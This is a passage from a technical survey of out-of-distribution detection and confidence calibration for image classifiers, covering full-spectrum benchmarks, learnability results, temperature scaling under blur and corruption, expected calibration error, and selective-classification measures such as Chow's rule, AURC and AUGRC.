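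CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, can classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet. It converts an image and each class name into lists of numbers and uses the similarity between them as the logit for that class. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP detected far out-of-distribution images substantially better than an ordinary classifier of the same size, but had no clear advantage on near ones. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, beat the ordinary classifier on both kinds after they added a trained last layer.

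They warned against drawing conclusions about CLIP, because most detectors could not run on it and the only one designed for it was equivalent to maximum softmax probability. Researchers have since built others. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares its own method with LoCoOp, which adjusts the text prompts attached to the class names. The 2023 CLIP figures are therefore a baseline for detectors built on image-text models, but weak evidence of the best that such models can do now.

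### Rejecting pictures that the classifier gets right

Standard OpenOOD tests contain no degraded pictures of known classes, so a detector can score well by flagging anything unusual, including noisy pictures of those classes. Zhang and colleagues added a second test, called full-spectrum detection, which counts altered pictures of known classes as known. This test includes 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, along with ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2, a new collection of ordinary photographs. The unknown-class pictures stayed the same.

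On ImageNet, the near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points under full-spectrum evaluation. Maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near classes and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far ones. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, fell from 0.74 to 0.61 on near classes and from 0.91 to 0.83 on far ones. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest fall on near classes, from 0.73 to 0.66. Training with AugMix and scoring with SHE gave the best full-spectrum AUROC on near classes, 0.70.

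The pooled figures understate how poorly the scores do on altered pictures. ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so altered pictures make up slightly more than half of the known-class set. The AUROC over a pooled set is a weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts, so a fall from 0.76 to 0.61 implies roughly 0.47 on the altered pictures. This means that when an altered picture of a known object is compared with a picture from a class the network never learned, the altered picture is slightly more likely to be scored as the less familiar of the two.

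The classifier's accuracy was 76% on the original photographs and 54% on the whole known-class set, which implies about 35% on the altered pictures. Declining to answer would therefore have been better for about two-thirds of the altered pictures, yet the benchmark counts every such rejection against the detector. Only a fifth of the altered pictures come from ImageNet-C, so the test also cannot isolate the effect of blur or noise.

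Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz attribute the rejection of easy pictures to a common design they call reject-or-classify. Before classifying a picture, the system discards it if its novelty score exceeds a threshold, regardless of how clearly the classifier would identify it. Their alternative converts the novelty score into an extra logit for "unknown" and applies softmax to all the logits together. A slightly unusual picture with a very strong zebra logit can then still be classified as "zebra".

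### Whether the target should be novelty or error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that novelty is the wrong target for a safety monitor. The monitor's job is to stop wrong answers, and unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for wrongness. They call the alternative out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right:

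scope of f = all x for which f(x) equals the true label

A perfect monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. Because the set is specific to one network, retraining the network changes what the monitor should reject.

They first argue that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34, which was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No step marks an obvious boundary, so anyone who builds a test set of "unusual" images has to choose where the boundary lies.

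Even a perfect novelty detector makes mistakes about when to abstain, wherever the boundary of the distribution falls. Suppose it receives the 10,000 original pictures and 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 2, and treats all the copies as outside the distribution. It rejects 8,040 pictures that the network would have labelled correctly, and lets through the network's 630 errors on the originals. At a factor of 4 it does better, since 6,210 of its 10,000 rejections prevent an error, but the same 630 errors still pass. For unknown classes, such as trucks, it no longer rejects pictures that the network would have labelled correctly, because any label the network gives them is wrong, but the errors on ordinary pictures remain.

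Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors with two network designs on 27 sets of unusual images, including unknown classes, degraded images and adversarial attacks. They report that very good results at detecting novel images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by these results does not identify the best one for catching errors. They also found that removing misclassified images from the data used to fit a monitor improves it.

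*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* independently reached a similar position. It compared how well scores from four research fields filter out a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, corrupted images, images of unknown classes and images of unseen subtypes of known classes. Maximum softmax probability performed best overall, beating methods whose designers had reported gains over it on narrower tests. By 2024, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, had fully adopted the error-based target.

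The new target does not remove the ambiguity that motivated it. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog is "still a dog", and the answer matters as much for defining an error as for defining novelty. If the original label stands, a monitor that accepts a lucky guess of "zebra" for the nearly black photograph has done its job, but the same guess gets no credit under the scoring rule of Lee and colleagues.

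An error-based test also measures only the errors on images that someone has collected and labelled. A monitor that scores well on changes in blur and brightness may still fail on an unfamiliar object, where some measure of novelty may be the only signal available. Guérin later co-authored *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework that keeps both error and novelty as criteria. Its example is software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. The framework assigns separate monitors to three threats: operating conditions the system was not designed for, inputs that fit those conditions but differ from the training data, and signs in the network's internal states or outputs that it is behaving abnormally.

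*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out of model scope" differently. Its rule rejects an image when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. This rule would deliberately reject some correct answers because they lacked a sound basis.

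### What a detector can learn from known classes alone

All these methods are limited by learning only from known-class pictures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm can succeed under that condition. They consider situations that each consist of a known distribution, an unknown one and the share α of unknown-class pictures at test time, which the algorithm never observes. They call detection learnable over a family of situations if a single algorithm, given enough known-class data, comes as close as desired to the best rule available to it in each situation.

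Their first impossibility result concerns overlap, where the same picture could come from either distribution. For any fixed rule, the risk is

R(α) = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

The risk of a fixed rule is (1 − α)R_in + αR_out, where α is the share of unknown-class images, R_in is the error rate on known-class images and R_out is the error rate on unknown-class images. The risk therefore changes linearly with α. If the unknown images completely overlap with a single known class, accepting everything gives a risk of α and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. The best achievable risk is the smaller of the two, which rises and then falls as α increases. A rule that is best at α = 0 must accept everything, so at α = 0.9 its risk is 0.9, when 0.1 was possible. More training images cannot help, because they contain no information about α.

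Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when no image belongs to both the training distribution and the outside one. This happens if the available rules have limited flexibility and at least one accepts infinitely many inputs as in-distribution, because the training images leave too many places where unknown ones might lie. For fully connected networks, detection when the distributions don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite but astronomically large, and the network may also need to be very large.

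Detection is learnable if the unknown-class pictures always lie at least some fixed distance from the known ones and certain technical conditions hold. The nearest-neighbour score then achieves it, given enough data. The far pictures in OpenOOD correspond to this case. Near pictures may overlap with the known ones, and Fang and colleagues left the theory of overlap open. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC and again concludes that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

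Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these conclusions too pessimistic for practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of training pictures needed may differ from one situation to another. Separation alone is still not enough, even with no restriction on the rules, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Their learner does succeed when a gap is guaranteed. It in effect accepts every picture within the gap distance of some training picture, which is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1.

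They suggest that practical detectors work because real benchmarks happen to have such favourable properties. The gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and a trained network's features can remove it. In the two-feature example, the donkey lies 0.36 from the nearest training zebra, while the correctly labelled blurred zebra lies 0.89 away.

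## Calibration and what image degradation does to it

A detector of unfamiliar pictures only has to put pictures in the right order, and a threshold does the rest. A doctor who reads "80%" next to a diagnosis needs the number itself to be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

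This condition covers only the probability of the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier gives a picture 0.80 for zebra and 0.15 for giraffe, the condition applies to the 0.80 but not the 0.15. A stricter version requires every class probability to be calibrated, but most studies measure the weaker one.

Calibration is measured over a set of images, so it depends on the mix of images in that set. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 95% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 80% of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated. But it is underconfident by 15 points on the sharp images and overconfident by 15 points on the blurred ones.

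### Computing the calibration error by hand

A reliability diagram groups a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few images.

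Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

The mammal classifier gave its ten pictures confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.45, and the answers at 0.94, 0.62 and 0.45 were wrong. The calculation below uses bins 0.2 wide.

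| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 6 | 0.945 | 0.833 | 0.112 | 0.067 |

The ECE is 0.103. With bins 0.1 wide, the same ten answers give 0.269, because the answers at 0.45 and 0.55 now fall in separate bins, where each one's confidence is far from its accuracy of 0 or 1. Grouping the answers into five bins of two gives 0.151. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, a 2019 critique, pointed out that the original definition of ECE leaves the choice of bins open.

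Wide bins can hide calibration errors in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.82 and gets them all right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 40 right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 shows that the classifier is underconfident by 0.18 in the lower bin and overconfident by 0.18 in the upper one.

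Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because a bin with few answers shows a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten answers a confidence of 0.80, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. The average gap is about 0.10 with ten answers and about 0.01 with 1,000. These gaps bias the measured calibration error upward. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the bias depends on accuracy, since the share of correct answers varies less by chance in a bin where the model is nearly always right. They also found that, in one family of networks, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

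*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins holding equal numbers of answers give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width, though they don't eliminate the bias. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE from a finite sample without extra assumptions. Researchers often supplement ECE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the class probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). It needs no bins, but it measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more pictures right.

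### Calibration and ranking are different properties

A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its error-detection AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every right answer a confidence of 0.60 and every wrong one 0.59 has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.30. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes how a model can be calibrated but useless by returning the overall class frequencies for every picture.

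Calibration and discrimination can also change separately on medical images. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks that turn medical images into features, found that standard recalibration methods cut ECE by 54–77% across six tests, while AUROC for telling diagnoses apart changed by only about 0.001. When the benchmark corrupted the images, some networks still separated skin-lesion diagnoses well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1. Across 43 test cases, the loss of calibration and the loss of discrimination were only moderately correlated (0.63), so a developer who monitors AUROC alone can miss a loss of calibration.

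### Overconfident networks and a one-number correction

Guo and colleagues started the current line of work on calibration by comparing an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100. The five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

They then changed one factor at a time. ECE rose when they made the network deeper or wider, or added batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to make training easier. It fell when they increased weight decay. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but the pattern is consistent with how cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits once a network classifies its training pictures correctly. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test pictures got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities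 became less reliable.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one constant T before softmax, as ODIN's first step does. An engineer chooses T after training by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled images not used in training. In the earlier example with logits of 6, 3 and 1, T = 2 halves the logits and lowers the top probability from 0.946 to 0.766. A T below 1 raises the confidence of an underconfident model. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

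When there are more than two classes, changing the temperature T can change how pictures rank by confidence. Suppose one picture has a single serious competing class, with a logit 3 points below the top one, and another has nine competing classes, each 5.5 points below. At T = 1 their scores are 0.953 and 0.965. At T = 3 they are 0.731 and 0.410, because the nine weaker classes together now take a large share of the probability. ODIN relies on this change in ranking, whereas temperature scaling aims only to correct the level of confidence.

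The method worked well on pictures like those in the calibration set. The ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a table of numbers, overfitted the small calibration set and raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test pictures come from the same distribution, which would not be true if the test pictures were taken in fog or through a dirty lens.

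### Why one temperature cannot fit every severity

Suppose a three-class network gives every sharp picture the logits 6, 3 and 1. Suppose also that blur shrinks these logits, but the network's confidence falls by less than its accuracy.

| Pictures | Accuracy | Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1.5 | T that matches accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 85% | 6, 3, 1 | 0.946 | 0.854 | 1.5 |
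| Moderate blur | 60% | 4.8, 2.4, 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 2.8 |
| Heavy blur | 40% | 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.642 | about 7 |

Fitting the temperature on sharp pictures gives T = 1.5, which leaves the network overconfident by 19 points under moderate blur and by 24 under heavy blur. Setting T = 2.8 corrects the overconfidence under moderate blur but lowers confidence on sharp pictures to 0.66, which is 19 points too low. The right temperature depends on how far accuracy has fallen relative to the logits, which can't be determined from sharp pictures.

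The type of damage matters as well as its severity. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested a related technique that returns a list of plausible classes for each ImageNet picture and uses clean pictures to set how long the lists should be. With the same setting, the lists contained the right class for 75% of pictures under the heaviest brightness change, but for only 5% under the heaviest loss of contrast, where 76% of the lists were empty.

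### Calibration under growing corruption, 2019 to 2021

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under image corruption. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set (16 corruption types at five intensities). They compared the plain softmax score with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, dropout at test time and an ensemble of ten networks. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across the corrupted versions.

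| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as corruption intensity increased. Temperature scaling still gave better calibration than the plain network, but its advantage shrank on the worst corruptions. On CIFAR-10 it cut the plain network's median ECE by about 60%, but cut ECE for the worst quarter by less than 40%. The ensemble held up best. Extra weights alone did not explain its advantage, since doubling the filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high intensity.

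These were all convolutional networks, which build up their features from small patches of neighbouring pixels. Minderer and colleagues tested whether newer designs behaved the same way by measuring 180 models, including vision transformers (the family of ViT-B/16) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated models on clean ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, their ECE still rose with severity, but more slowly than that of the other families, both before and after temperature scaling.

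Minderer and colleagues also found that larger models in a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but under heavy corruption the larger ones were better calibrated in most families. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. One ResNet design had a temperature-scaled ECE of 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 after 12.8 million and 0.0185 after 300 million. The researchers therefore suspected that the architecture was responsible, though they did not isolate which part of it.

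They found calibration to be a secondary concern for a system that can abstain. They compared two networks of the same family, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assigned a fixed cost to each abstention and a higher cost to each error. The more accurate network had a lower cost at every abstention rate up to 70%.

### Underconfident models since 2025

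*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer). The recent networks were all pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

On clean ImageNet images, the recent networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident where earlier networks had been overconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while ViT-B/16 was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT-B/16, so ConvNeXt's error was mostly a uniform shortfall in confidence that a single parameter could correct.

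Hekler and colleagues then applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. The older networks' ECE rose with severity, as in the earlier studies, but the recent networks' ECE fell, even though their accuracy fell too. On the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-V2, the recent networks' ECE also fell, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

Part of the improvement comes from two errors offsetting each other. The network starts out underconfident, and corruption generally lowers confidence by less than it lowers accuracy. Su and colleagues found that confidence fell about three-fifths as much as accuracy in networks trained from scratch. Suppose a network starts with 86% accuracy and 77% confidence. If corruption lowers accuracy by 30 points and confidence by 18, they end at 56% and 59%, and the network looks well calibrated. If it lowers accuracy by 50 points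 and confidence by 30, they end at 36% and 47%, and the network is overconfident. On this account, ECE is low at the severity where the two errors happen to cancel.

That does not explain everything, because Hekler and colleagues also found that the recent networks drifted less towards overconfidence than the older ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption. Its confidence scores must have followed its accuracy more closely than the three-fifths ratio implies, which helps anyone who has to use one network in changing conditions.

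Recalibrating an underconfident network on clean images can remove its advantage on degraded ones. The fitted temperature is below 1, which raises every confidence score, including scores on degraded images that were already high enough. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. All the other recalibration methods tested also made EVA's calibration worse at those severities. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 still benefited from recalibration, and the Swin transformer barely changed.

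Hekler and colleagues found that the new pattern did not hold for medical images. They adapted ImageNet-trained networks to breast ultrasound, skin-lesion photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers on all four tasks. On corrupted skin-lesion photographs, ECE rose along with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the networks' behaviour on ImageNet comes from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, and that architecture alone does not guarantee it. The study did not separate the effects of pretraining, architecture and training recipe, and six networks are too few to settle the question.

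*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence on pretraining, from 420 models trained on eight tasks. The researchers tested natural shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, camera location or staining method, but not synthetic blur or noise. Under these shifts, networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method was added. A further test indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than from the models' greater size. This does not conflict with Minderer and colleagues' result on pretraining data, because they varied the amount of data among networks that were all pretrained, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

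Work from 2026 is less encouraging for specialised fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images and found an ECE of 0.400 for one of them under moderate artificial cloud. Applying the correction fitted on clean images left it at 0.403. *CRS-Bench* found that the ECE of one pretrained medical model on retinal photographs rose by 0.128 on average under corruption and by 0.418 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, the largest rise was 0.038.

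Strong ImageNet models therefore no longer fit the 2017 view that networks are uniformly overconfident, or the older rule that corruption always worsens calibration. The corruption rule still holds for many networks working on images unlike their pretraining data. A developer can't tell from a model's age or accuracy whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure this on images from the intended use.

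### What each remedy needs in advance

Remedies for miscalibration differ in how much a developer has to know about the damage before it occurs.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Extra cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on clean pictures | Labelled clean pictures | Almost none |
| Temperature fitted on artificially damaged pictures | A guess at the damage | Almost none |
| Temperature predicted from the picture's conditions | Labelled pictures from several conditions | A small prediction step |
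| Temperature set by distance from known pictures | Stored features of known pictures | A neighbour search |
| Clean calibration set plus unrelated pictures | A small unrelated collection | Almost none |
| Training on damaged pictures | A guess at the damage, before training | None |
| Ensemble | Nothing about the damage | One full pass per network |

The most direct fix is to fit the temperature on artificially degraded images. Tomani and colleagues proposed this in 2021, applying random distortions to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the method works only as well as those distortions match the ones that occur later. In the invented blur example, calibrating on moderately blurred images would give T = 2.8 and leave the network underconfident in clear weather.

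A system could avoid this compromise by estimating how damaged each picture is and choosing T accordingly. A 2022 method by Yu and colleagues learns to predict a temperature from the domain a picture comes from, such as a particular camera or set of conditions. It needs labelled calibration pictures from several domains that represent the conditions the system will be used in. Roschewitz and colleagues call that assumption highly impractical, but it may be more realistic than they suggest for a fixed camera with a few known failure conditions, such as night and rain.

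Density-aware calibration, from 2023, does not need data from several domains. It measures how far a picture's features lie from those of known pictures and adjusts the temperature for that picture. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped substantially on mammograms from a different scanner, made calibration worse in some combinations on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks. A distance score does not directly measure whether the classifier gets an unusual picture wrong, and the same weakness makes novelty detectors reject a noisy picture of a zebra.

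Adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set can improve calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, equal to about a tenth of the ordinary calibration images, for all eight tasks, including the medical ones. For single networks, the recalibration methods that used these extra images gave the best calibration under shift, and simple temperature scaling was the most consistent of them. An energy-based method designed for shifts did no better once every method had the same extra images. Adding the textures often raised ECE on ordinary images. This would be expected if the textures raise the temperature for every image, though the result does not establish that mechanism.

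Developers who can retrain the network can also try to improve calibration during training. Roschewitz and colleagues combined a penalty on very confident outputs with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right class slightly below 100%. Without later recalibration, networks trained this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them the ECE was half that of ordinary training. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than another. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a newer training method and reports lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

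Training on degraded images can improve a network's answers as well as its confidence scores. But the developer has to choose the distortions before training, and a network that has learned to handle blur may remain overconfident in fog. Another problem is that standard calibration methods assume a single certain label for each image, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes. If a nearly black photograph keeps the label "zebra", the method fits confidence to how often the network matches the label, which may differ from how often a person could justify that label from the image.

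Ensembling doesn't require knowing in advance how images will be degraded, because averaging the networks' predictions lowers the top score wherever they disagree. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembling on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed the benefit on natural shifts with ensembles of three, and their best results overall came from ensembles of pretrained networks.

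Recalibrating each member of an ensemble before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while recalibrating the averaged output gave better calibration on ordinary pictures. Adding the texture photographs helped single networks but often made ensembles worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it further.

Ensembles also have limits when the damage is severe. In *Beyond Accuracy*, they helped only partly with cloud-covered satellite images and left large errors. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which tends to be less certain far from its training examples, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

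## Turning a score into a decision to answer or abstain

To make a classifier abstain, an engineer has to choose a threshold for its confidence score. The engineer can calculate the threshold from how bad an error is compared with a refusal, but this works only if the scores are true probabilities. Another way is to try thresholds on labelled images and keep one that gives an acceptable error rate, which works only if later images resemble the labelled ones. Image degradation tends to break both conditions.

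### Chow's rule

Engineers call the cost-based threshold Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who wrote about character-recognition systems in 1957 and about the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose that an error costs 1, a refusal costs r and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Answering is no more expensive than refusing when 1 − p ≤ r, so the rule is:

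answer if p ≥ 1 − r, otherwise abstain

If the loss from a refusal is a tenth of the loss from an error, r is 0.1 and the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.90. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, half the loss from refusing. At p = 0.80, it is 0.20, twice the loss from refusing. With ten classes, the top probability is never below 0.10, so the classifier should answer every picture when r is 0.9 or more.

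The rule treats the confidence score as p. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and r = 0.1 for a refusal. If a network gives 100 foggy pictures a score of 0.95 but is right on only 60 of them, it answers all 100 under the rule, with an expected penalty of 5 and an actual penalty of 40. Refusing them all would have brought a penalty of 10. Underconfidence does less harm. If the network gives 100 pictures a score of 0.85 but would be right on 95, it refuses them all for a penalty of 10, when answering would have brought a penalty of 5. A needless refusal adds at most r per picture to the penalty, while an unwise answer can add up to 1 − r, which is nine times as much at r = 0.1. Overconfidence is therefore the more dangerous fault when the penalty for refusing is small.

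Chow's rule does badly on the ten mammal pictures for this reason. With r = 0.1, it answers the five pictures that score above 0.90, including the truck at 0.94, and refuses the other five, for a total loss of 1.5. Refusing all ten would give a loss of 1.0. A threshold of 0.95 would give 0.7, but choosing it requires knowing that the answer at 0.94 was wrong, not just the losses assigned to errors and refusals.

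Jaeger and colleagues argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most systems do not need calibrated scores, because an engineer can choose the threshold using labelled validation pictures. Scores that rank pictures well are enough to meet a practical target, such as refusing only 20% of pictures or keeping errors to at most 5% of answers.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

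A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls and the system answers more pictures. For the ten mammal pictures, the curve stays at zero for the first three, jumps when the system answers the fourth, which shows the truck, and never returns to zero. Two curves can cross, so one system may be better at low coverage and another at high coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is roughly the average selective risk over all coverages. The mammal classifier's AURC is about 0.15, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would lower it to 0.06. AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, and Jaeger and colleagues recommended it in 2022 as the main measure for failure detection.

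Three of those four researchers later co-wrote a criticism of it, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that selective risk divides the errors by the number of pictures answered, so an error near the top of the ranking counts heavily at every low coverage. Among ten pictures, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.01.

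This weighting can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose each of these invented systems ranks ten answers by confidence:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the wrong answers | 1st and 10th | 4th, 5th and 6th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

System B is less accurate and ranks its errors worse, yet it has the better AURC. The last row is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all pictures, including those the system refused. For simple right-or-wrong scoring, the area is

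AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy. It equals half the chance that, of two pictures drawn at random, both are errors or one is an error with a higher score than the other's right answer. Improving either accuracy or ranking always improves it.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They compared DeepGamblers, which learns a score during training, with the entropy of predictions averaged over dropout passes. The DeepGamblers system was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the dropout system had the better AURC. A few very confident errors out of 446, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, caused the reversal. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five datasets.

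Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, object to AURC for a different reason, that it depends too much on accuracy. In their example, one model predicts share prices with 95% accuracy and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Another is 40% accurate but gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4, so an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 never loses. The first model still has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.05 against 0.12. It also has the better AUGRC, at 0.025 against 0.18 by the formula above.

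Under Chow's costs, the accurate model has an expected cost of 0.05 per prediction if it always answers. The other model's is 0.6r, because it refuses 60% of the time and never errs, so it is the better choice whenever a refusal costs less than a twelfth as much as an error. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages over all coverages, including many that a given user would never choose. When the user has a target accuracy, Galil and colleagues therefore favour measuring how many images a model can answer at that accuracy.

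### Which ImageNet classifiers rank their errors well

Galil and colleagues tested 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accuracy on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, could not reach 95% accuracy at any threshold, because more than one in twenty of even its most confident answers were wrong.

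EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL could not meet a 95% requirement. Someone who chose between them by accuracy or AURC would have picked the wrong network for that requirement.

Error-detection AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 over the 523 networks, with a median of 0.85. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03, so more accurate networks were no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The best networks were all vision transformers, and no other type answered more than 30% of pictures at 99% accuracy. But vision transformers trained by other recipes did not share this advantage. Galil and colleagues examined pretraining, optimisers and image augmentation but found no clear explanation.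 In eight pairs of networks that differed only in pretraining on a larger ImageNet, pretraining raised AUROC by just 0.0016.

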